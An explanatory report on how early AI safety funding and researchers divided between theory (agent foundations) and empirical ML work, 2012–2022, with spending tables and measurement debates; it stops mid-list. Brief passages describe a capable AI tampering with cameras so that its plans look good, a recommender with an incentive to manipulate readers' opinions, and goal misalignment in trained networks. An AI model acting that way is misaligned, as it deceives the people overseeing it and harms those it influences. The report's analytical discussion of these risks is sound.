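# How early AI safety funding and researchers divided between theory and empirical work, 2012 to 2022

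## Theory and empirical work in early AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and especially how to keep control of systems that may one day surpass human ability. In the early 2010s the field was tiny, and nearly everyone in it worked at one of two institutes, one in Berkeley and one in Oxford. By 2022 it had several hundred researchers, many of them at the companies building the most capable AI systems.

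Much of the early technical research was mathematics about idealised agents. As the field grew, most research came to involve training and testing neural networks, or designing methods for them. Estimates of how far the balance shifted depend heavily on which work is counted as theoretical and which as empirical.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on idealised agents. An agent here is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and it is idealised if a theorist can specify its reasoning exactly, even if no computer could run it. The main topics are decision theory (what makes one choice better than another), logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one has not had time to work out) and self-reference (how a program can reason about itself and programs like it). Researchers mostly do this work without experiments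 on existing AI systems.

The name "Agent Foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In July 2016, MIRI added a note to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explaining that it had renamed its agenda to distinguish it from a second one it was about to pursue in parallel.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the problems using a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Standard causal reasoning holds the opponent's move fixed and compares the options. Defecting scores 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates,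 and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects, so the program defects. Its copy runs the same code and also defects, so each gets 1 point when both could have had 3.

The mistake is holding the copy's move fixed. Neither program can physically affect the other, but both must produce the same output, so the outcomes worth 5 and 0 cannot happen. A better theory would evaluate "what if I cooperated?" by changing the copy's move as well, but nobody had a satisfactory general rule for doing that. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should happen if the opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches the program's choice only 98% of the time. They expect real systems to face such cases because other actors will often predict a system's actions well but imperfectly.

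Progress on theoretical problems in AI safety takes the form of a definition, a theorem or a proof that some approach cannot work. Soares and Fallenstein compare this work to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree to the end, but programmers can use the ideal player to explain why a practical shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent theory for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent machine.

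### Machine learning safety

Machine learning (ML) safety research involves training, testing, explaining or overseeing ML systems for the sake of safety, or designing methods for doing so. The best-known early experiment is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper addressed a practical form of an old worry, that a system will pursue the goal its designers wrote down, which may differ from the one they intended.

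In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher score, called the reward. For many tasks, no one knows how to write a good scoring formula. Most people can recognise a backflip, for example, but few could define one in terms of joint angles and velocities. Christiano and colleagues therefore had the system learn the score from human judgements. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, called the reward predictor, learned to give higher scores to the clips that people picked. The robot's controller trained on those predicted scores, and its new behaviour supplied new clips for people to compare.

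The link between scores and choices is a simple formula. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

so that equal totals give 50% and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. (The working version also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.)

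The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, after which the robot could do backflips, land upright and repeat. They also tested standard robotics tasks that, unlike the backflip, have a known score. They hid the score from the learner, and with 700 human comparisons it performed nearly as well as it did with ordinary training. Training sometimes failed when the team collected all its comparisons at the start. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. A theorist might have predicted this kind of problem, but the researchers observed it in practice and found that continuing to collect feedback during training helped.

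### Conceptual alignment work

The method works only if a person can judge the behaviour by looking at it. A far more capable system might propose plans and show people a predicted video of the results. If it found a plan that tampered with the cameras so that the footage looked excellent whatever really happened, people would approve the plan and the training would reward it.

Conceptual alignment work is non-experimental reasoning about how to get learned systems to pursue what people want. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, developed a method for this work. ARC rejects a training algorithm as soon as its researchers can tell a plausible story about how the algorithm eventually breaks down, which lets them dismiss most candidates without implementing any. According to ARC, this covers many ideas quickly but may miss strategies that exploit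 some helpful feature of real ML systems.

Conceptual work is hard to classify as either theoretical or empirical. Its subject is machine learning, as in the backflip experiment, but its daily practice looks much more like the work on copies and prisoner's dilemmas. Estimates of how much "theory" the field did can change a good deal depending on whether they include conceptual work.

### The main organisations

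MIRI, which called itself the Singularity Institute until 2013, was the main home of agent foundations. MIRI (2015) described the whole challenge as too large for one group and said that it specialised, for instance in scenarios where smarter-than-human AI first appears as newly written software rather than as a copy of a human brain. Its work was never purely theoretical, and its research page, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, lists a machine learning agenda alongside the agent foundations one.

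The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. It worked mostly on broad strategic questions about humanity's future, with some technical research, and closed in 2024. The computer scientist Stuart Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016, which gave AI safety a base in academic computer science. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which started in San Francisco in 2015, both had small safety teams that worked mainly on machine learning.

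Two funders recur throughout. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the field's largest donor. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, awarded an early round of research grants in 2015, mostly with money from Elon Musk.

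### Takeoff

One popular explanation for the move away from theory is that researchers changed their minds about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. The boundary is loose, since a textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes slow takeoff as gradual improvement over "months or years".

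Other writers define takeoff more by its shape than by its length. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with an acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. A later Open Philanthropy report made takeoff measurable by defining it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. On any of these definitions, a slow takeoff need not be a late one. The blog post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* warns that a smooth takeoff could well end at an earlier date.

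People who expect a fast takeoff have reason to prefer theory. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski finds the main reason in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: if capability jumps suddenly, nobody can solve alignment by trial and error. Experiments on today's weak systems may then reveal little about the system that matters, and researchers have to understand alignment before the jump. The argument is stronger if the jump comes from a program that improves itself, because everything afterwards depends on whether the first version reasoned correctly about its successors, which is a question about self-reference.

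Others thought theoretical work was worthwhile whether takeoff was fast or slow. Soares and Fallenstein expected an understanding of the basic problems to help whether smarter-than-human systems were ten years away or a hundred. Their claim was about when such systems would arrive, but it did not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, and he still later founded a centre for theoretical research.

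Expecting a fast takeoff also does not by itself imply favouring theory. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended aiming current safety research at fast scenarios because these leave less time for anyone else to do the work, but their advice leaves open whether that research should use proofs or experiments. According to the summary in *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, fast takeoff favours work on hard technical questions and slow takeoff favours work on governance and institutions, but hard technical questions can still require many experiments.

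### Why anyone wants an estimate

Donors want to know which areas are neglected because an extra researcher probably adds more where few people already work. Soares and Fallenstein used this reasoning when they restricted their agenda to "uncrowded" problems. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar added up the field's budgets, partly to find neglected areas. He concluded that MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent research project and that, to diversify, the field needed more people to lead research on machine learning problems.

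Nine years later, Paul Christiano (2026) made roughly the opposite complaint. He wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the safety community was undervaluing ambitious theoretical work of the kind ARC does, even though he gave ARC only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. ARC's theory concerns explanations of neural networks, which is very different from the decision theory of 2014. Both complaints rest on a belief about where the field's effort was going.

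In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied to twelve reviewers, four of them Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers, who had assessed recent MIRI papers for a grant decision. Reviews like these help a donor judge the quality of a line of work, but they don't show how much of it others already fund.

Methods descended from the 2017 experiment became a standard part of training chatbots, while the theory of how a program should reason about its copies has had no comparable use. A fair comparison of the two approaches has to account for how much effort went into each. If a dozen people produce nothing usable, that is much weaker evidence against an approach than if several hundred do.

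No government, university or funder keeps an official series of AI safety research by type, so anyone who wants one has to build it by counting money, people or papers. Farquhar chose money as "a little more objective and easier to assess", but described its main defect: a researcher who leaves a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI may cost roughly ten times as much without doing ten times the work. Headcounts avoid that problem but require deciding how to count people who work on safety part of the time. Papers are public and usually easy to date, but Soares and Fallenstein's agenda came out as a technical report in 2014, and MIRI then scheduled it for a Springer anthology in 2017, the year in which six authors published the backflip experiment. A simple count of papers for 2017 would give the two equal weight.

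## Deciding what counts as theory and what it is a share of

Whether an estimator counts dollars, people or papers, the result is a fraction:

$$\text{theory share} = \frac{\text{agent foundations}}{\text{chosen total}}$$

Anyone calculating theory's share of AI safety work has to decide, before counting anything, which work counts as theory and how broadly to define the field. The numerator and denominator must use the same unit and cover the same period.

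### The choice of total

In a hypothetical field of ten full-time people, two work on agent foundations, one does conceptual alignment work and five do ML safety, so eight work in technical safety. The other two study strategy and governance. Outside the field, 30 university researchers work on topics that are relevant to safety, such as making image classifiers more reliable, but don't think of themselves as safety researchers.

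| Chosen total | People | Theory share | Share if conceptual work also counts as theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 8 | 25% | 38% |
| All safety work, including strategy | 10 | 20% | 30% |
| All safety work plus relevant academic research | 40 | 5% | 8% |

For the same group of people, the share working on theory can range from 5% to 38%, depending on what counts as theory and which total is used. The choice of total can also create an apparent trend. If ten more people join to work on governance, agent foundations falls from 20% to 10% of all safety work but stays at 25% of technical safety. Technical safety is the better total for measuring the balance between theory and experiment, because hiring a policy researcher does not make technical research more empirical. McAleese (2022) estimated in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* that the field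 had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. On those figures, theory's share of all safety researchers would be three quarters of its share of technical researchers.

The last row of the table is flawed because it adds 30 academics to the total but none to the count of theorists, even though some academics work on decision theory and mathematical models of ideal agents. If three of the 30 do, the theory share is 5 out of 40, or about 13%.

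### Borderline cases

MIRI's research after 2016 is the most important case because MIRI was the main organization working on agent foundations. Its second agenda, Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems, dealt with AI descended from current techniques, so by subject it belongs outside agent foundations. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020) wrote that "about half" of MIRI's research since 2016 had gone to this agenda. A commenter replied that MIRI had never done much on it because the key researchers left. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed, adding that staff still looked at the problems periodically but mostly didn't find them tractable enough to focus on. Leech accepted the correction. If the two theorists in the ten-person field worked at MIRI, wrongly assigning half their work to the new agenda would have cut the theory share of technical safety from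 25% to 12.5%.

In 2017 MIRI began new projects that involved much more hands-on programming. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explained its policy of not disclosing research by default and made a case for software engineers to join. One aim of the projects was to find new foundations for optimisation as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small corrections. This work does not fit well as either theory or empirical work. It involved a lot of programming, but its purpose was to replace current machine learning, and outsiders cannot tell how staff divided their time. Undisclosed research is therefore best put in a separate class, with theory's share reported twice, once counting all of that research as theory and once counting none of it.

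MIRI's own labels don't settle how to classify a paper either. In a 2018 fundraising post, MIRI mentioned a forthcoming paper on "the inner alignment problem" alongside its recent agent foundations results. The problem is that a trained network might pursue a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. The paper counts as conceptual alignment work, whoever paid for it, because it is an argument about a learned system.

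Paul Christiano's conceptual research is similarly mixed because it concerns machine learning but involves no experiments. Much of it assumes that general AI could come from existing techniques without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. McAleese counts conceptual research as technical and gives the example of "eliciting latent knowledge", ARC's name for getting a system to report what it knows even when the footage is misleading, as with the tampered cameras. The work therefore belongs in the denominator, but whether it also belongs in the numerator remains open. It is best to list it separately and give theory's share both with and without it, as in the table.

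Assistance games are closer to pure theory. In these models, which researchers at CHAI developed, a robot and a person share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average. If the robot first lets the person veto the plan, and the person does so exactly when it is bad, the average rises to 6. The robot therefore does better by letting the person switch it off.

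This result is about idealised agents and needs no experiment to establish it. But the models came from inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning technique for inferring goals from behaviour, and CHAI's researchers hoped to build systems on the same principle. A proof of this kind arguably belongs with agent foundations, while a program that learns preferences from real people belongs with ML safety, so assigning all of CHAI to one side will misclassify some of its work.

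Causal models of agents raise the same issue inside a company laboratory. A researcher at DeepMind might draw a diagram with arrows from a system's decision to everything the decision affects. Suppose a news recommender is rewarded for clicks. Its choice of articles changes readers' opinions, and their opinions change what they click on, so the diagram shows that the system has an incentive to shift those opinions. Researchers can prove general theorems about such incentives without training a model, which makes the content of this work close to agent foundations. An estimate that counts DeepMind's whole safety team as ML safety will leave this work out of the theory share.

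Formal verification also consists largely of proofs, but usually proofs about real software. A network that reads handwritten digits may mistake a 3 for an 8 after a change to the image too small for a person to notice. A verification method tries to prove that, for a given image, no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer. This is ML safety, however mathematical the paper, because it studies a trained network. The method needs an exact statement of what to prove, and as one commenter on Leech's post pointed out, nobody can yet write one for "doesn't manipulate us". Research into what that statement should be is conceptual work.

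### Selecting by motive or by topic

Most verification papers come from academics who may never have thought about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Whether those papers belong in the total depends on the definition of safety research.

One way to decide what counts as AI safety work is by its motive. McAleese defines AI safety as work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes most research on self-driving cars and biased algorithms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a broader definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and find it in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Farquhar also used motive in the 2017 budget tally, excluding people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency "for other reasons".

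The other rule is to classify work by topic. Leech counts anything that helps with controlling very advanced AI, regardless of who does it or why. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, also counts broadly. It draws on a collection of hundreds of millions of academic articles, too many for anyone to investigate why each was written.

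Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, and Jess Riedel, a physicist, argued over the two rules after Riedel and Angelica Deibel released a bibliographic database of safety research. Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if concern about the safety of transformative AI had motivated it, and excluded papers that researchers would probably have written anyway. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. A paper did not have to mention it, because some authors work in places where the subject would look strange.

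Steinhardt objected that the result favoured well-known safety organisations. The database included one paper on image classifiers by Dan Hendrycks but omitted another he led that year, which had four times as many citations. The main difference Steinhardt saw was that the first had co-authors at DeepMind. The database also included a verification paper by Steinhardt and two colleagues but omitted comparable work from Zico Kolter's group. Steinhardt thought such gaps would hurt junior PhD students most.

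Riedel conceded that the database favoured safety organisations, which were easier to cover because they answered emails asking for lists of their work. But he thought the missing papers were borderline, since their authors might well have written them even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt answered that, by that standard, about half of DeepMind's papers in the database would have to be removed, because they covered almost the same topics and some built on the Kolter group's work. Riedel agreed and said he would drop most of them.

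Steinhardt then imagined that a small group at MIRI had worked on verification and made little impression on other academics. He thought its papers would probably have qualified. In reality, two early papers from university groups opened up promising approaches that many others extended. This seemed to Steinhardt a strictly better outcome, yet the rule excluded such papers. He suspected that judging motive often meant judging the brand. Riedel replied that MIRI would have explained the link to transformative AI in the paper, making it easier for a non-expert to see, or perhaps to imagine. To resolve the inconsistency, he would rather exclude the hypothetical MIRI papers too.

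Riedel's main defence was that there were far too many relevant papers to include them all, and he was running the database as a side project. Steinhardt suggested including at least the early work that had started an important line of research. Riedel liked the idea but said he couldn't judge importance himself, and he had already found that following citations took too long for the number of new papers it turned up.

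Theory's share is higher when papers are counted by motive than when they are counted by topic. Nearly all agent foundations work qualifies by motive, because few people outside the safety community had a reason to write about a program that cooperates with its own copy, but much research on robustness and verification does not. Suppose there are 10 agent foundations papers and 40 relevant ML papers, and academics would have written 20 of the ML papers anyway. The theory share is then 20% by topic and 33% by motive. As more mainstream researchers take up safety topics, the motive rule excludes more of their work, so estimates based on it will understate the move away from theory.

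Riedel is right that one person cannot apply a topic rule by hand to all of machine learning, but Steinhardt's complaint about consistency matters more here. A motive rule gives a usable share of a narrow field if it is applied strictly throughout. If it is applied strictly to universities but leniently to DeepMind, the result is not a share of any clearly defined field.

### Adding academic research

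Leech's estimate shows how much a topic rule can enlarge the total. He first put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. He then estimated the fraction of their work relevant to controlling advanced AI:

$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

Here $C$ is the fraction of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and $S$ is the fraction that aims to make present systems safe. $CS$ is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with present safety, and $SL$ is the fraction of present safety research that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech then discounted the academic work by 80%, so five units of it count as one unit of research aimed directly at advanced AI.

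Leech set the values by judgement, so invented ones can illustrate the formula. If $C$ is 80%, $S$ 5%, $CS$ 5% and $SL$ 10%, then $SR$ is 0.9%, and a field of 90,000 academics contains the equivalent of 810 relevant researchers, or 162 after the discount. If 100 people work directly on safety and 25 of them do agent foundations, the theory share is 25% for that group alone, 10% with the discounted academics included and under 3% with the full 810. Nobody knows how to measure $SL$, which appears in both terms of the formula. Lowering it from 10% to 1% cuts the discounted academic contribution tenfold, to about 16, and makes the theory share 22%.

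Leech concluded that academics probably contributed at least as much, to within an order of magnitude, as organisations and independent researchers working directly on safety. He was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in the exact numbers, and he warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs. Some of his choices made the estimate conservative. He left out industry and every academic field except computer science, and he counted university centres such as FHI and CHAI on the direct side. He also combined strategy with technical research on that side, so his academic figure can't be added to a purely technical total without separating the two.

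As a check, Leech listed nine useful ideas from academia over about two decades. They include AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent from 2000, and the Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Both are theory about idealised agents, so including academic work raises the count of theory as well as the total. Leech also thought that two pieces of direct safety work from 2019 alone were more significant than the academic examples. Buck Shlegeris, a critic, said this fitted poorly with Leech's view of how productive the two groups were.

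Shlegeris believed that alignment needs focused attention and guessed that the direct researchers did about 70% of the work by value. On that guess, the 810 academics in the example count as 43 direct researchers, a discount of about 95%. Adding them to the 100 direct researchers lowers the theory share only to 17.5%. Another commenter could imagine that not knowing about the risk made a researcher's work 10% less useful, or 98% less. The two inclusion rules are the extremes of this scale, since selecting by motive discounts such work by 100% and selecting by topic doesn't discount it at all.

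### What a published share must state

A reader can interpret or recompute a theory share only if its author gives:

- the total by name, such as "technical safety spending", along with its size, unit and year
- the rule for including work, whether by motive or by topic, and any organisations exempt from it
- whether the author sorted individual projects or assigned whole organisations to one category
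- the share with conceptual alignment work counted as theory and the share without it
- the treatment of MIRI's work after 2016, with its undisclosed research shown separately
- the discount applied to academic work, if the total includes any, and whether academic theorists also appear on the top line

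## Counting spending by organisation, 2012 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar's estimate of AI safety spending, which AI Impacts republished in February 2017, covers 2014 to 2017. His spreadsheet has 45 budget lines, so anyone can recompute the totals under different rules. Farquhar did not calculate a theory share, but if all of MIRI's budget counts as agent foundations and nobody else's does, theory falls from 100% of technical safety spending in 2014 to 39% in 2016. MIRI's spending nearly doubled over those two years, but other groups' technical spending rose from nothing to $2.8 million.

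### How Farquhar built the estimate

Farquhar included projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field pointed out to him. If an organisation worked on safety only part of the time, he estimated the fraction from its mix of projects. He used grant abstracts and project websites to classify each line of spending as technical safety, strategy, ethics, outreach or rationality training. He left out near-term policy, which probably explains why he omitted three of FLI's 37 awards from 2015: one on autonomous weapons, one on legal liability for harm by AI systems, and one for a conference on AI and jobs.

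Farquhar counted money in the year it paid for work, not the year a funder announced it. This matters most for the FLI awards, many of which ran for two or three years. He assumed that recipients spent none of their award money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. For example, MIRI's $250,000 award adds $92,500 to 2016 and $77,500 to 2017.

The assumption that recipients spent nothing in 2015 is doubtful. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI spent $2.9 million that year, 89% of it on these grants, mostly as first instalments. That is about $2.6 million, or 37% of the roughly $7 million it had awarded, so Farquhar seems to have counted the first instalment a year later to allow for the months that money takes to pass through university bureaucracies. But FLI expected most projects to start by September 2015, according to *$11M AI safety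 research program launched*, its press release announcing the awards. Four months of work by the academic recipients would add about $0.4 million to technical spending in 2015 and cut the theory share for that year from 70% to 60%. Counting their whole first instalment in 2015 would cut the share to 47%.

Farquhar had no published budgets for the companies' safety teams, so he asked some of their researchers, and some people outside industry, how much time each team member spent on safety. He then assumed a cost of $300,000 per full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. For 2016, he estimated $450,000 for OpenAI, assuming that one researcher worked on safety full time and another half time. His $1 million for DeepMind covers one established researcher and three new hires. He counted half a researcher for Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory at the time.

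The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded the project on research priorities that produced the estimate. FLI later used the figures in *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt, and repeated Farquhar's view that strategy and outreach had not kept up with the field's growth.

### The theory share

The table groups Farquhar's spending entries, shown in millions of dollars. MIRI's row combines its general budget with its FLI award. The deep learning row includes the three company teams and, from 2016, CHAI, because Farquhar labelled all four as deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning that uses neural networks).

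| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Deep learning teams | 0 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 2.60 |
| Other academic grants | 0 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| All technical safety | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| All safety work | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |
| Theory share of technical safety | 100% | 70% | 39% | 37% |
| Theory share of all safety work | 54% | 50% | 28% | 20% |

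The 100% theory share for 2014 depends on how Farquhar treated FHI. He counted its whole $0.8 million budget as strategy, although he noted that it also did limited technical work. If a quarter of that budget had paid for technical work other than agent foundations, the theory share would have been 83%.

Theory's share of spending on all safety work falls too steeply after 2016. For 2017, Farquhar added a guess of $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. He had counted none of the $920,000 it spent in 2015, and only $40,000 of its spending in 2016. Without CFAR, the 2017 lines add up to $9.1 million, and theory's share falls from 28% in 2016 to 23% in 2017, instead of to 20%. The 2017 total of $10.5 million is also slightly too high, because the spreadsheet's lines add up to only $10.1 million even with CFAR. The ethics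 and outreach rows in the published table are swapped for 2016 and 2017, but this doesn't affect the totals.

Outside MIRI, all the technical money in 2015 went to company teams. In 2016, about 59% of the non-MIRI money went to the deep learning teams, with more than a third going to DeepMind alone. The remaining 41% went to 20 university and independent research projects, all winners of FLI awards.

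### The 2015 Future of Life Institute awards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received nearly 300 applications for its first grant round and funded 37. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million to Elon Musk's money. The awards went to 32 research projects, four conferences or training programmes, and a strategy centre under Nick Bostrom at Oxford, which received $1.5 million. FLI's annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The amounts FLI listed for the 37 awards add up to $6.7 million.

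Two of the technical awards were clearly for agent foundations. The larger, $250,000, went to Benja Fallenstein at MIRI. The Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* describes the project as work with toy models of agents that do not resist correction by their programmers, and toward a formal theory of agents that are part of the environment they reason about.

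Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 for a project on self-reference, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. Suppose a program is to replace itself with an improved version that will take only actions it can prove are safe. The old program must be able to rely on those proofs. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent proof system cannot prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system could "prove" that any action was safe. Researchers had found partial solutions on paper, which Kumar planned to implement in software. Although the project involved programming, it still studied idealised agents. Farquhar listed it as academic work, so it does not appear in MIRI's share.

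Bas Steunebrink at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, received $196,650 for a very different approach to studying self-improving systems. He argued in his proposal that proofs about such systems need unrealistic assumptions, and suggested small, reversible changes that a system would keep only if they worked well in practice. He planned to build and test learning systems, so the award fits better under ML safety, even though the underlying worry was the same as Kumar's.

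The Future of Life Institute awarded Stuart Russell $342,727 for *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. This award is harder to classify as theoretical or empirical because the work was meant to produce both a mathematical framework for aligning a machine's values with a person's and experiments with methods for doing so. The project centred on an assistance game. Paul Christiano received $50,000 for conceptual alignment work on systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if consulted.

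Most of the other technical awards had little to do with idealised agents. Percy Liang at Stanford received $255,160 for work on learning algorithms that detect when conditions differ too much from their training and switch to a safe fallback. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State received $200,000 for work on systems that act cautiously in situations their designers didn't anticipate.

Farquhar classed 21 of the 37 awards, including MIRI's, as technical. Those 21 were worth $3.41 million in total. Fallenstein's and Kumar's awards make up 8% of that, and adding Russell's and Christiano's in full raises the figure to 20%. Even with all four counted as theory, theory's share of the technical funding in this round was much smaller than its share of technical spending in Farquhar's estimate for 2016.

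Open Philanthropy thought that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the round's winners. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets had led some strong applicants to withdraw. Much of the academic money therefore went to probabilistic reasoning, software verification and planning, so the round is poor evidence that the field was already concentrating on neural networks, the kind of system that later mattered most.

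### MIRI and FHI from 2012

American non-profits file annual tax returns, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects MIRI's. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Spending | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.31 | 1.63 |
| 2013 | 0.70 | 1.72 |
| 2014 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| 2016 | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| 2017 | 2.12 | 5.94 |
| 2018 | 3.66 | 5.71 |
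| 2019 | 6.05 | 4.76 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 7.84 |
| 2021 | 6.81 | 25.56 |
| 2022 | 5.33 | 1.91 |

Farquhar's general budget lines for MIRI for 2014 to 2016 are all within about 1% of the filings, and his 2017 forecast of $2.08 million was only 2% below the $2.12 million that MIRI eventually reported. MIRI's own estimate in its end-of-year fundraising post was less accurate, at roughly $1.9 million (MIRI, 2017). In April, MIRI had predicted that it would spend $2.1 million to $2.5 million that year, and it blamed the shortfall on higher turnover among its researchers.

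The rest of the 2017 forecast is much less certain. Theory's share of technical spending is still 37% when the filed figure replaces the MIRI forecast, but the other $3.58 million is forecast spending by company teams and university projects that do not file separate returns. Farquhar called his 2017 data a very loose guess.

He was right to count money when organisations spent it, as the income column shows. MIRI received $5.94 million in 2017, nearly three times what it spent. Counting its income instead of its spending would raise theory's share of the technical safety total from 37% to 62%, although MIRI could not have hired researchers that year with money it was saving for later. The gap was even larger in 2021, when MIRI received $25.56 million and spent $6.81 million.

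MIRI's spending nearly halved between 2012 and 2013, but its spending on theory probably did not. In 2012 it ran a large public conference, the Singularity Summit, which it sold at the end of that year. Its income from services, such as conference tickets, fell from about $295,000 in 2012 to $1,200 in 2013. Salaries made up a third of its spending in 2012, compared with 55% in 2017. MIRI warns against simple comparisons across these years, because it reorganised in 2013 and changed its accounting method in 2014. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists a full audit for each year from 2016 onwards, but only an accountant's review, which is less thorough, for each year from 2012 to 2015.

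FHI's spending is harder to trace because FHI was part of the University of Oxford and filed no tax return of its own. Farquhar's figure of $0.8 million for 2014 came from a conversation. If FHI had spent the same amount in 2012 and 2013, MIRI would have accounted for 62% of the two institutes' combined spending in 2012 and 47% in 2013. The 62% overstates the theory share because MIRI's 2012 budget included the conference. The 2013 result depends almost entirely on the guess for FHI. If FHI spent $0.5 million instead of $0.8 million, MIRI's share would rise to 58%. Farquhar's categories place all of FHI outside technical work, so under his rule the theory share of technical spending would be 100% in both years.

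### How far the errors could move the share

Treating MIRI's whole budget as theory is reasonable for 2014 and 2015. Open Philanthropy, explaining a 2016 grant to MIRI, described agent foundations as the main focus of MIRI's research up to then. But MIRI also spent money on other things. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) lists a month-long colloquium series, AI policy work, many public talks, and new hires for fundraising, writing and office management. The administrative costs do little to distort the comparison, since Farquhar's $300,000 for each company researcher also includes overheads. Public outreach is a bigger problem, but the accounts on ProPublica do not separate it from research.

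MIRI's research became more mixed when it took up its machine learning agenda, which was one of its priorities from August 2016 according to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). Apart from the colloquium series, MIRI held three workshops on each agenda in 2016. By the end of the year, two of its seven researchers, Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey, were working on the machine learning agenda. Subtracting two sevenths of MIRI's budget would reduce the 2016 theory share of technical spending from 39% to 28%, which is too large a correction because the agenda started only in the middle of the year and Carey arrived in September. The 2017 share is even less certain, because MIRI began new programming-heavy projects that year and hired its first engineers for them. Its filings do not show how much those projects cost, so 37% is best read as a maximum for MIRI's contribution.

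Farquhar also appears to have counted a little of MIRI's money twice. His 2016 figure for MIRI's general budget is close to everything MIRI spent that year, and MIRI's income already included $83,309 from FLI, but he added a separate $90,000 for the same award. Removing the $90,000 changes the theory share by about one percentage point.

The company figures could be wrong by much more. If Farquhar had overestimated them by a factor of two in 2016, the theory share would be 48% instead of 39%. If the companies had actually spent half as much again as he thought, it would be 34%. Two of his entries look too high:

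- DeepMind's $1 million for 2016 would pay for more than three researchers for a full year, but most of its new hires arrived right at the end of the year. Keeping DeepMind at its 2015 level of $0.4 million gives a theory share of 45%.
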